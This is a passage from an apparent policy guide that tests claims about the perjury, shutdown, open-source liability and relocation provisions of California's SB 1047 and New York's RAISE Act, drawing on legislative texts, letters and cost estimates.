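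Suppose the company's testers had reported an easy way around the model's safeguards, but she never opened their report and her certificate didn't mention it. The June amendments required her to describe the materials she had reviewed. If she listed only those she had read and drew honest conclusions from them, the omission is careless but isn't perjury. If she swore that she had reviewed all the test results, she lied about her own conduct. The case is harder if she stated without qualification that the company had complied in every respect, but didn't know whether it had. A prosecutor could then rely on the rule about unqualified statements. She could probably have protected herself by reading the report or by saying what she had not checked.

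Finally, suppose she did read it, knew the model had failed a test named in the protocol, and swore that it had passed. That is perjury if a prosecutor can prove what she knew, and an email with the report attached would be strong evidence. Brookings notes that lying about such a document might deserve criminal liability, given the size of the harms the bill addressed.

Prosecutors rarely charge perjury and juries convict even more rarely, according to Brookings, because intent is hard to prove. The threat mostly serves to make people take a document seriously. Brookings gives no figures, so a consultant should treat this as an informed opinion and could ask the state's Department of Justice for the numbers. Brookings also reports a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the charge against a developer for other reasons. The worry has some merit, because county district attorneys prosecute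 most crimes in California and nothing in the bill stopped one from bringing a perjury case. Wiener often reassured people that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, but that limit applied to the bill's civil penalties.

Ball offered two pieces of evidence that the criminal risk went beyond lying. One was that the Senate Appropriations Committee, whose staff estimate what bills will cost the state, had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the main costs of SB 1047, according to Hyperdimensional. The listing shows that the bill expanded the scope of a crime, which the bill's official digest also stated. It doesn't show which conduct would be criminal, and a fiscal committee has to consider jail costs whenever a bill extends a criminal offence, even if it expects few cases.

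Ball also cited a clause on jury instructions, which he said would let the Frontier Model Division define perjury for juries, using factors such as how rigorous a company's safety protocol was and how it compared with those of its competitors. If he had been right, a company with an honest but mediocre protocol could have lost a perjury case over it. But the clause covers "actions involving violations of Section 22603", the section of the bill that set out developers' duties, whereas perjury is an offence under the Penal Code. The listed factors also make little sense in a perjury trial, since the quality of a protocol is almost no evidence of whether an officer lied. A jury would consider them when deciding whether a company had been careless. And the Division could only propose instructions, which the Judicial Council, the body that makes policy for California's courts, was free to reject.

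### The exchange of letters

Wiener answered the investors on 1 July, the day before the Judiciary hearing. He called Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail "categorically false" and a "scare tactic". He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, whether on a tax return or a driving licence application, and that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model do not qualify. He also called Andreessen Horowitz's milder statement about "civil and in some cases criminal liability" misleading, partly because he thought it implied that the bill covered startups.

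He was right about the law, and his letter is a sufficient answer to Y Combinator. But he overstated his case in places. He told the investors that the criminal exposure they described "simply does not exist in the bill". That is true of Y Combinator's version of the claim but not of Andreessen Horowitz's. In his next paragraph, he concedes that people who lied to the government would face criminal liability. The comparison with a driving licence also makes the certificate look simpler than it was, because an applicant for a licence knows her own address, while an officer certifying a frontier model would be writing about risks that specialists disagree on.

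Andreessen Horowitz built its reply of 2 August on that difference. The firm conceded that Wiener is "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", but said the precise standard is wilfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act together with knowledge of the facts. This correction doesn't help the firm much, because an officer who makes an honest mistake lacks the knowledge on either account. The firm's main argument is that officers would have to swear to inherently imprecise matters, such as the magnitude of possible harms, and might then face charges if they left out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood".

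The text doesn't support the last part. It covered harms that a model might "reasonably" cause, so leaving out a far-fetched one would not make the certificate false. An imprecise estimate isn't a lie either, if the officer believes it. American chief executives have been in a similar position since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which makes them certify company accounts under threat of criminal penalties for knowing falsehoods. Those accounts also contain estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. The law has critics, but it suggests that executives can sign such documents without giving up their business.

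The firm made a stronger argument about how lawyers would react. It expected them to advise clients to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates longer and less useful to the regulator. It cited research on financial reporting, which found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure went with worse decisions by analysts. This evidence is indirect, because a safety certificate is a different document with different readers, but the problem is plausible, and the drafters could have reduced it by limiting what the certificate had to cover. The firm also said that startups would need expensive outside lawyers, but this applied only to the few, if any, that trained a covered model.

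Whether another of the firm's arguments was accurate depended on the version of the bill. The firm wrote that software developers had never before had to certify a product's risks under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". The exemption certificate had required this. After the June amendments, developers had up to 30 days after release to submit the release certificate, and the annual certificate applied only while a model was in use or available.

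The letter defends only the firm's mildest statement. It offers no support for Midha's claim that developers would face criminal liability for what their users did, or for Y Combinator's sentence. It also misquotes the statement it defends. In the interview, the statement was that the bill would impose liability "on model developers", and Wiener quoted it that way, but the letter puts "startups and their founders" inside the quotation marks. A consultant who received only the August letter would have thought the whole dispute was about whether the bill contained a criminal provision. The bill did contain one, which applied to officers who knowingly swore to something false, and possibly to those who swore without knowing whether it was true.

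### What the committees did with it

The privacy committee's staff had seen mostly the mild version of the claim, because the investors' statements gained attention after the staff had finished their analysis. They included CalChamber's phrase among the arguments in opposition without comment. In their opening pages, they rebutted several other misconceptions about licensing, startup costs and the "kill switch", but didn't mention criminal liability.

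The analysis gave members little help in judging the phrase. Its summary says that developers must submit an annual "certification of compliance" but omits the words "under penalty of perjury", which appear only in the bill text that staff reprinted from page 19 onwards. A member who read the summary and then the opposition's letter would have seen a warning about criminal liability but no provision it could refer to. One sentence explaining that the bill made it a crime to lie in the certificate would have been enough. Staff knew the clause well, because their own amendments rewrote it and added a requirement that the officer describe what she had checked. They left the wider enforcement scheme for Wiener to restructure with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

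That committee was well placed to settle the point. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *2023–2024 Bill Summary* lists five lawyers on its staff, though they had 513 bills to handle over the two years. It files SB 1047 under damages and civil penalties, which suggests that the committee saw it mainly as a civil liability bill. The committee's analysis is dated 1 July, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Wiener's letter has the same date, so staff would have had little time, if any, to consider it. Wiener told the hearing that he accepted the committee's amendments on enforcement and whistleblowers. The perjury clause survived them, since Andreessen Horowitz was still quoting it in August.

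At the hearing, Wiener raised the subject himself, saying the bill was "not going to send any AI developers to prison". He explained that the perjury provision was standard and punished only lies, and asked opponents to stop making the claim. Bennett then repeated that developers faced criminal liability and described the certificate as a guarantee. Wiener replied, correctly, that the bill required no guarantee. A lobbyist for Andreessen Horowitz was present but could only register the firm's opposition.

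No member asked either side about perjury. Joe Patterson, who had also heard the bill in the privacy committee, worried that the penalties might be "heavy handed", and Wiener, the bill's author, answered by talking about civil suits. The chair, Ash Kalra, said he had read Wiener's six-page letter and found it "very thorough". This was the only sign during the hearing that a member had looked into the investors' claims, and Kalra had done so by reading Wiener's reply to them. The letter was accurate about perjury, but it repeated Wiener's mistake about the $100 million floor, so a member who trusted all of it would have accepted that mistake too.

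### Removing the clause

In August, Wiener removed the perjury provision. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the bill would then impose only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities. Wiener said that the August amendments as a whole had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders".

Neither the July text nor the August text allowed an officer to be jailed for failing to foresee misuse. The amendment changed only the consequences for an officer who lied, so it was not an admission that the jail claim, which he had called a scare tactic six weeks earlier, had been true. An amendment shows that a bill's author found a provision more trouble than it was worth, and staff reading the bill's history later shouldn't treat it as evidence for the claims made against the original.

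Wiener had reasons to drop the clause even though his opponents had misdescribed it. He needed several paragraphs of legal explanation to correct a claim that Y Combinator repeated in one sentence. Removing the clause also met the narrower objections about judgments under oath and ambitious prosecutors, which had some merit. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference because perjury convictions are so rare.

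That may underestimate the clause, since a penalty can affect behaviour even if no one is convicted. A civil penalty for a false statement is a modest expense for a company that spends $100 million on a single model, especially if the company pays it on the officer's behalf. The officer herself would have risked jail, which would have given her a strong reason to read the testers' report before she signed.

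## Checking the claim that a bill would end open-source AI

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, repair its safeguards and switch it off. It loses these powers once it publishes the model's weights, the trained parameters that make the model work. Anyone can then download a copy, modify it and run it privately, and the developer can't recall it. Brookings reported that a committed person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

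Opponents of SB 1047 raised a real difficulty. A developer can't publish a model's weights if it must be able to shut the model down wherever it runs, and it may decide not to publish them if it is liable for what other people do with the model. Briefings often combined these two arguments, but a consultant has to check them separately. The shutdown argument can be checked by reading a definition in the bill, but the liability argument requires predicting how courts and companies would behave.

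### The shutdown clause from February to August

Every version of the bill required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model, but the drafters kept changing the definition of a full shutdown.

| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | Whose copies counted |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | The model, "including all copies and derivative models" | Those held by "a person" |
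| 5 June | Same | Those held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for standard licences |
| 18 June amendments, kept in July | Training, "a covered model" and derivatives | Derivatives had to be "controlled by a developer", but "a covered model" had no such limit |
| Final text, August | Same three things | Models and derivatives both had to be "controlled by a developer" |

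The bill as introduced defined a "person" as any individual, company or other non-governmental group, so the spring definition covered a student's laptop as well as the developer's servers. The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had the same wording, and the drafters did not replace it until 5 June. The bill defined "developer" separately, and the drafters did not use that word here, which weakens the possible defence that they must have meant the developer, on whom the duty fell.

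The spring text came close to banning the open release of covered models, because it required developers to be able to shut them down and no company could have stopped every copy of a model it had published. A model with a positive safety determination was exempt from this requirement. But to make that determination, the developer had to allow for later modifications, and a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The near-ban would have affected few companies at first, since staff believed that no existing model had reached the bill's main threshold.

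In the California Legislature's 5 June version, the definition covered only machines held by "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". A copy on a private laptop no longer counted, but one running in a large data centre might have. A new exception removed most such cases by excluding models obtained under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. Open-weight models usually come with a licence of this kind, because anyone who accepts the standard terms can download the files.

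In the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, staff reprinted CalChamber's complaint that the exception was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The clause was clumsy, but the quotation made it look worse by changing "granted by the licensor" to "created by the licensor" and stopping before the words about discretion and negotiation, which gave the exception its meaning. The correct sentence was on page 22 of the same document, among the provisions that the committee was deleting.

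The committee's amendments of 18 June replaced this definition with a list of three things a full shutdown had to stop: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Staff wanted to exclude copies outside the developer's control, and the wording on derivatives did that. But they also deleted the licence exception, the bill's clearest protection for open-weight models, and put no such limit on "a covered model".

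A lawyer could read the new list in two ways. The bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so arguably "a covered model" meant only the developer's original and downloaded copies were exempt. However, a downloaded copy of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP also fitted the definition of a covered model, and courts often assume that drafters who limit one item in a list but not the next did so on purpose. A court would probably have preferred the first reading, which fits the staff's stated aim, but a company about to publish a $100 million model might have wanted more certainty.

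The August amendments settled the matter by limiting the shutdown requirement to "a covered model controlled by a developer", as the California Legislature's final text puts it. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide, explains that developers therefore had no duty to shut down copies of released weights that other people were using.

### Which text the critics were describing

The claim was closest to true in the spring, before its best-known versions appeared. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, raised its concerns in May 2024, when the definition still covered copies held by "a person". After the Legislature passed a much narrower text, the coalition wrote in a statement on the possible veto that "those concerns remain".

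In June, ten people from think tanks and advocacy groups, including the International Center for Law & Economics, sent Wiener and the Legislature a joint letter. They conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, but called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Their description of the bill matches the 5 June text. They based this prediction on liability and the limited duty exemption. They did not mention the shutdown clause, which by then had its licence exception.

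The prediction was too strong. Models at "today's frontier" were below the bill's threshold. In the same letter, the signatories also objected that computing costs fall so fast that a rival who trained its model half a year later might face no regulation. If that was right, open developers who stayed a little behind the leaders would often have escaped the bill. Any phasing out would have been limited to the largest and most expensive models of the day.

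The signatories could have found better support in the 5 June text. It would have required developers to take reasonable safeguards to stop people using a covered model "to create a derivative model that is used to cause a critical harm", and to review those safeguards periodically, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users could not remove or bypass them. A company that publishes weights would struggle to do either, because users can easily strip safeguards out.

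Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the claim most bluntly on 12 July, writing that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI", as Fortune (2024) reported. His post praised another critic's argument but named no provision, so it gave staff nothing to check. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists no new version between 3 July and 19 August, so LeCun and the critics who wrote in early August were all writing about the version with the definition that left "a covered model" unlimited.

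One of them was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose essay other opponents later cited (see "What the rival claims changed: amendments, a veto and later bills"). In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) wrote that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model over a certain threshold. She expected programmers to hesitate if they feared that the models "they download and build on will be deleted", and said this would devastate the open-source community. She argued that university researchers would suffer too, because they and their students depend on open models.

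Even if the clause did cover downloaded copies, the argument would have a gap. A developer has no way to delete a file of weights from someone else's computer, so a company under such a duty would withhold the model rather than publish it and threaten to delete it. Brookings attributed this stronger argument to Li, writing that she objected because developers can't control models after release, but her essay doesn't make that argument.

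Brookings judged it "ambiguous" whether Li had misrepresented the bill, because the phrase "a covered model" had no qualifier. That seems fair, since Li presented the less likely reading of a badly drafted clause as the only one. But Brookings was wrong to add that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required developer control, since the versions from February to May referred to "a person".

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off (House Science Committee, 2024). But many startups already take this risk when they rent access to a hosted model and build on it, since the company can withdraw the model at any time.

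Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, saying the bill "is clear" that a developer need not be able to shut down a model it no longer possesses, for example after open-sourcing it. He intended this, and a court would probably have read the bill that way, but the text was not clear, and he amended it later that month to add the missing words. Marcus, who supported the bill, made the same point more carefully in *Dear Fei-Fei*, his reply to Li, presenting it as his understanding of the latest version.

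Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California then wrote to Newsom on 15 August, asking him to veto the bill. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly about the amended text. They welcomed several of the changes and no longer mentioned kill switches. They still argued that the bill gave developers an incentive to keep their most capable models closed, and that this would harm competition and outside scrutiny. The new definition of full shutdown could not resolve this objection, which was a prediction about incentives.

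Later critics were less careful about which version of the bill they were criticizing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, wrote to Newsom on 22 August, the date of the last amendments. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill "could hinder" the use of open-source models through a patchwork of state rules and requirements that were "perhaps impossible to comply with". The letter cited no clause, and its warning was so qualified that it can hardly be false. For support, it cited Lofgren's letter of 7 August, which was about the July text.

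Even the law professor Mark Lemley made this mistake, in a September interview published by Stanford Law School as *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming*. He said that open-source developers could not track changes to their code and "ensure that an 'off switch' is effective", but the bill no longer required them to. His point that compliance would still burden them was better, because the final text kept other duties concerning modified copies.

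### Could open-source developers "rest easy"?

In June, the Assembly privacy committee's staff had tried to settle the argument by writing, on the second page of their analysis, that the open-source community could "rest easy knowing the models they download will not contain an immutable kill switch". Taken literally, this was a fair description of the amended bill, which did not require developers to build a switch into the weights. Staff explained that a company could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trained or ran the model.

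In their previous sentence, staff wrote that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control", but the amendments applied that limit only to derivatives. Staff could have made the text match their description by adding the same few words after "a covered model", as the August amendments eventually did. The wording deserved closer review because staff knew the clause had caused what they called "constant consternation" among open-source developers.

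The analysis gave some reassurance to people who download models, but it also left out the liability of companies that publish them. Under the same amendments, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative "can cause or enable a critical harm", and had to take reasonable safeguards against harm from derivatives. Staff's own doubt about vouching for a model after other people had fine-tuned it is most serious for open-weight developers, because a company that hosts its model can decide what fine-tuning to allow.

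### Liability without a shutdown clause

Suppose two companies have each trained a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. One sells access through its own servers, where it can refuse dangerous requests, close suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses. The other wants to publish its model's weights, but users could then remove the refusals within an hour, and the company could do nothing about it. A duty of reasonable care might allow the first release but prevent the second, even in a bill that never mentioned shutdown.

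Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that SB 1047 favoured closed models over open ones. It was right in the sense that open developers had fewer ways to meet the standard the bill set for both. Lofgren thought that "the natural response" to liability for other people's misuse would be to stop releasing open models. This argument, which did not depend on the kill switch, is the stronger part of her letter.

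The bill would have deterred the release of some models more than others. Liability covered critical harms such as mass casualties, so a company could publish a model's weights if its tests found no serious risk of such a harm. The June amendments had also excluded harms from publicly accessible information, but the final text limited this exception to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The final text also favoured developers by narrowing harms "enabled" by a model to those "materially enabled" by it. Writing for one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin (2024) explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch.

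Supporters would add that the bill was meant to deter the release of a model that helps people make weapons. Whether deterring such a release is a drawback depends on what the public would lose if the weights stayed private. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report in which the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them for the time being. The report is relevant, but it concerned the models then available, and SB 1047 was written for larger ones.

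The harder cases are models whose risks nobody can measure well. Lofgren pointed out that the science of testing was immature, and this matters more for open weights because their release can't be reversed. A company unsure about a hosted model can release it to a few customers and withdraw it if something goes wrong. With open weights that isn't possible, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise against release, even for a model that would have turned out to be harmless. The August amendments helped somewhat by requiring courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol and how well the developer had investigated the risks. A company that had done this work and still missed a danger would have had a defence.

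#### What tort law already required

Any estimate of the bill's effect has to start from the liability developers already faced. In their analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff cited the general rule in California's Civil Code that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The rule has no exception for companies that give their product away. Brookings concluded that SB 1047 mattered for open release only to the extent that tort law did not already impose a similar standard.

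Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was limited. The firm wrote that contracts usually govern the use of software, and that California courts defer to those contracts by barring negligence claims for purely financial losses. This argument has little bearing on mass casualties, because the victims would have no contract with the developer and would be claiming for injury or death. It matters more for a cyberattack that costs businesses $500 million without hurting anyone or damaging property. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss even when the parties have no contract, so SB 1047 might have gone well beyond tort law in such cases.

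The bill's supporters sometimes made the opposite mistake and wrote as if SB 1047 added almost nothing to existing law. Under existing law, a victim who sued over a published model would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, even though a criminal had chosen to misuse the model. Courts have little precedent for such a case. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue developers for violating specific written duties and seek penalties that rose with the cost of the model. It would also have required audits whether or not anyone had been hurt. A company might fear these rules more than an uncertain lawsuit, or it might welcome knowing what it had to do.

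The final bill would probably have made companies somewhat less willing to publish the weights of their most capable models, which would have been a real loss for open-source AI. But it would have come nowhere near ending open-source AI, because it would have had little effect on the much larger number of open models below its thresholds.

### The same claim in New York

New York's RAISE Act had no shutdown clause, so its opponents had to base their argument on liability. In a letter of 10 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) told the state's legislative leaders that the bill "would likely serve as a de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models there. In its online summary of the letter, the coalition dropped "likely" and warned that the bill would end up "effectively blocking the release of frontier open source models". (For the coalition's funding, see "Finding out who is behind a briefing".)

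The bill the legislature passed that month did restrict release. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The AI Alliance ignored this limit when it objected that developers would have to foresee "an indefinite range of downstream uses". A developer was also responsible for another person's actions only if its own conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was foreseeable and reasonable measures could have prevented it. The coalition called such standards "untested concepts". Courts have applied foreseeability in negligence cases for generations but have hardly begun to apply it to AI models.

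"De facto ban" exaggerated the bill's effect, though the bill might have discouraged a company from publishing a dangerous model, as SB 1047 might have. The phrase is plainly wrong for the law New York ended up with. The amendments Hochul negotiated removed the prohibition on risky releases and left duties modelled on SB 53, which a company can meet while still publishing its weights. The AI Alliance's letter, however, addressed the earlier text, which never took effect.

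California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and American developers have gone on publishing open weights. The startup Arcee AI released Trinity Large that January, and Google released Gemma 4 in April. Trinity Large uses about 13 billion parameters for each token, and Arcee trained it on about 17 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training computing by multiplying the two figures together and then by six:

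6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is roughly one seventy-fifth of the 10^26 FLOP at which a model comes under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Releases of this size show that SB 53 has not stopped companies from publishing smaller models, which was already clear from its threshold. They can't show whether the law led a company with a larger model to keep its weights private, because companies also have commercial reasons to do that and rarely explain the choice. The releases also don't test the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, or the limits on risky releases in SB 1047, which SB 53 left out. Better evidence would come from an American company that published a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP under these laws, or from the internal records of one that decided against it on legal advice.

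## Checking predictions that companies and investment would leave

In August 2024 the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which represents venture capital firms, warned that SB 1047 would encourage AI developers to relocate. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) added that "even a slight migration" of startups could reduce California's tax revenue. A consultant can't check a forecast like this without knowing which companies would leave, by when, how their departure would be measured, and what would have happened without the bill.

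With those details, the forecast might be that California's share of American venture deals would fall by five percentage points within two years of the bill taking effect. A change of two or three points wouldn't mean much, because the share moves anyway. It rose from 29.1 percent in 2023 to 31.7 percent in 2024, according to Axios (2026). Predictions about the few companies able to train a covered model need a different test, such as whether any of them has moved its headquarters or most of its researchers out of the state.

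### A study without an estimate

Opponents of SB 1047 could cite *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), in which the consulting firm Encina Advisors concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave. Encina did not estimate how many jobs or companies would go, and conceded that the loss was difficult to quantify. Instead it gave the state's existing totals, including 111,259 jobs and about $1.86 billion in state income tax. Those totals are for a statistical category that includes most research in engineering and the physical and life sciences. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to it, but most of its 3,496 establishments probably had little to do with frontier models.

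Encina relied largely on Andreessen Horowitz's interview with Midha to connect the bill with the departures. It cited him for the claims that the $100 million floor was unclear and that growing computing power would bring startups under the bill. A consultant who received both documents might have counted one source as two. Encina also cited research showing that attackers can get around models' safeguards, which suggests compliance might be hard but isn't evidence that anyone would move.

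Encina also made an arithmetic error in the study, describing a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32 percent increase, when it is 132 percent. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) repeated the error nine days later and left out Encina's caveat about quantifying the loss.

### The evidence in Andreessen Horowitz's letter

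Andreessen Horowitz gave more specific evidence in its letter of 2 August, noting that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost technology jobs since 2022. The figures come from CompTIA, a trade association, and cover the whole technology sector. A new two-person web design firm counts as much in the ranking as a new AI laboratory, so the ranking has little bearing on a bill about models that cost over $100 million. Investment is a better guide to companies large enough to build such models. Bay Area startups received 52.6 percent of global funding for AI startups in 2023, according to figures that Encina Advisors quoted to show how much California had to lose.

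The firm also named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities in other states. Its footnotes refer to Apple's plan for a campus in North Carolina, Tesla's move to Texas, and a move to Houston by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which has been a separate company from HP since 2015. All three announcements date from 2020 or 2021, well before Wiener introduced SB 1047. They show that large technology companies will leave California, or expand elsewhere, when they see an advantage. Hewlett Packard Enterprise wanted to save costs, and a company that moves to Texas gets cheaper offices, but moving would not necessarily have exempted it from the bill.

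The firm's most relevant example was of big AI companies responding to regulation: Apple and Meta had said they would withhold AI products from the European Union. But the article the firm cited for Apple concerns the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and the firm didn't specify which rules had led Meta to hold back its model. The examples also support a different forecast, that companies would withhold models from Californians rather than move away. That would probably be harder than withholding them from Europeans, because the leading developers have their own staff and many of their customers in California.

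The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act later used Europe to argue the opposite. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the EU's code of practice for AI. They said this proved it "was always a lie" that such safeguards were bad for business. The signatures are good evidence that those companies would rather comply than give up the European market, but weaker evidence that complying is cheap. Calling the code voluntary also overstates how free the choice was, because signing it is one way for a developer to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

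### Whether moving would have helped

Y Combinator told Wiener that companies outside California would be "free from this burden", which would create "a massive incentive" to move. Wiener repeated his point from the June hearing that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, and compared it with the state's privacy law. A company that moved to Austin would still have had to follow the same rules unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

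If Wiener was right, a large developer would have gained almost nothing by moving. He went further and wrote that predictions of an exodus had never come true and that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" at the forefront of technology. That is a forecast too, and his only evidence was California's continued growth, which doesn't show what the state would have gained with fewer rules.

Andreessen Horowitz disputed the legal premise, arguing that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. It said that nothing in the bill required a developer to do business in the state or have any other link to it, and courts presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders. The bill's definition of a developer indeed did not mention doing business in the state, and Wiener could have removed the doubt with one more sentence.

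The missing sentence probably mattered less than the firm suggested. A company that sells a model to Californians is acting in California, so a court could apply the bill's limits on release to that sale without reaching outside the state. It is less clear that a court could apply the bill's pre-training duties to training done in Texas. The firm's argument is strongest for a company that trains its model outside California and has no Californian customers.

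The firm also argued that the bill violated the Constitution by placing too great a burden on interstate commerce, citing *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court discussed the test the firm relied on but rejected the challenge to California's rules for pork sold in the state, although most of the affected farmers were elsewhere. Lawyers often make alternative arguments, but the constitutional argument doesn't support the forecast that developers would leave, because they would have had no reason to move if the bill governed developers nationwide.

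One company did report a move. In *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom with 228 signatories, Jeffrey Quesnelle of the startup Nous Research wrote that his company had "begun the process of moving our corporate offices" out of California because of the bill. This is much easier to check than Encina's forecast because Quesnelle named a company, an action and a reason. Staff could have asked him for the new address and the cost of his largest training run. If no run had come near $100 million, the bill would not have covered the company, which would have been moving because it feared the bill rather than because of any duty the bill imposed. California would still have lost the company, but a clearer explanation of the bill might have persuaded it to stay.

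### The forecasts in New York

On 29 May 2025, 30 investors and the investment firm DCG wrote to the leaders of New York's legislature about the RAISE Act. Ten signatories were from Union Square Ventures, one of the city's best-known venture firms. The letter, which Empire Report published as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), warned that strict and uncertain rules would push AI companies towards other states and countries.

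The investors' figures describe the size of the industry: more than 2,000 AI startups in New York City, 40,000 "AI-ready workers" and over $27 billion in investment since 2019. None is an estimate of what the bill would change. The startup count also covers a far larger group than the bill, which applied to models that cost $100 million or more to train and to some models built from them.

The version of the bill that the investors read required annual outside audits, and they argued that developers would face delays because there were too few qualified auditors. Staff could have tested this by asking auditors how many reviews they could do in a year and comparing the total with the number of covered developers. The final law doesn't require these audits, so nobody can learn from it whether the delays would have happened.

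R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a letter from eight trade groups and think tanks and one individual, had gone to the same leaders two weeks earlier. The signatories also gave the 2,000 figure, citing a report by the industry group Tech:NYC. They complained that the bill seemed to cover developers nationwide, whatever their location. This is awkward for the opposition when read with the investors' letter, because a developer can't escape a nationwide rule by leaving New York. The signatories' own prediction, that companies would hesitate to offer advanced tools in the state, fits their reading of the bill better.

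In June, the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, sent legislators a memo saying that the RAISE Act and other AI bills would "threaten to undermine New York's leadership" (City & State New York, 2025). *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, part of the network's public campaign, goes further. It opens with the claim that "hundreds of thousands" of New York jobs are at risk, and gives no source or method. Even 200,000 jobs would be five times the AI workforce that the investors had counted in New York City. The network may have meant jobs at companies that use AI, but then it would need to explain how safety duties for a few large developers would eliminate them.

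In a separate petition, *Stop the RAISE Act*, American Innovators Network predicted that startups would leave or shut down. The petition also covered two other bills, so it is unclear which of the three was supposed to cause the departures. NetChoice, a technology trade association, summarised its veto letter in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, warning of harm to "economic competitiveness" without giving any figures.

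### What compliance would cost

A company is more likely to leave if complying is expensive, so a cost estimate gives staff an indirect way to test a relocation forecast. Estimates for frontier AI bills are scarce. The most specific one for the RAISE Act comes from Rinehart (2025), an opponent of the bill at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, he had several language models read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would spend complying. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He described the first-year figure as roughly one full-time employee.

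If a company paid outside lawyers $1,000 an hour for all of the work, the highest first-year estimate would come to $2.8 million. That is less than 3 percent of the $100 million it takes to train a covered model. A company seems unlikely to move its headquarters to save that much, even if moving freed it from the bill. But the estimate leaves out costs that large developers probably fear more, such as delayed releases, penalties and the kind of model testing that Painter had priced for the committee in California.

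Rinehart had earlier tried the method on other rules, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers. One, a proposed federal rule, would have required frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies, or 333 each if there were 15. Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) concluded that the models "consistently" predicted much higher costs than the official sources. For this rule, however, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure and Grok's was close to it.

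The official figure is also questionable. If the 5,000-hour total had covered only five companies, it would have meant 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer. Several trade groups told the department that the total was far too low. Rinehart also cited a federal review of such estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

| Figure | Method | Source and funding |
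|---|---|---|
| 111,259 jobs and $1.86 billion in tax, of which "substantial portions" would go | Totals for a broad research category, with no estimate of the loss | Encina Advisors, which names no client; on a CalChamber website |
| "Hundreds of thousands" of New York jobs at risk | None given | American Innovators Network, funded at least partly by its members' industry |
| 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year of the RAISE Act | Answers from language models | Rinehart, published by the American Enterprise Institute |
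| 5,000 hours a year in total for the federal reporting rule | The agency's own estimate | Commerce Department |
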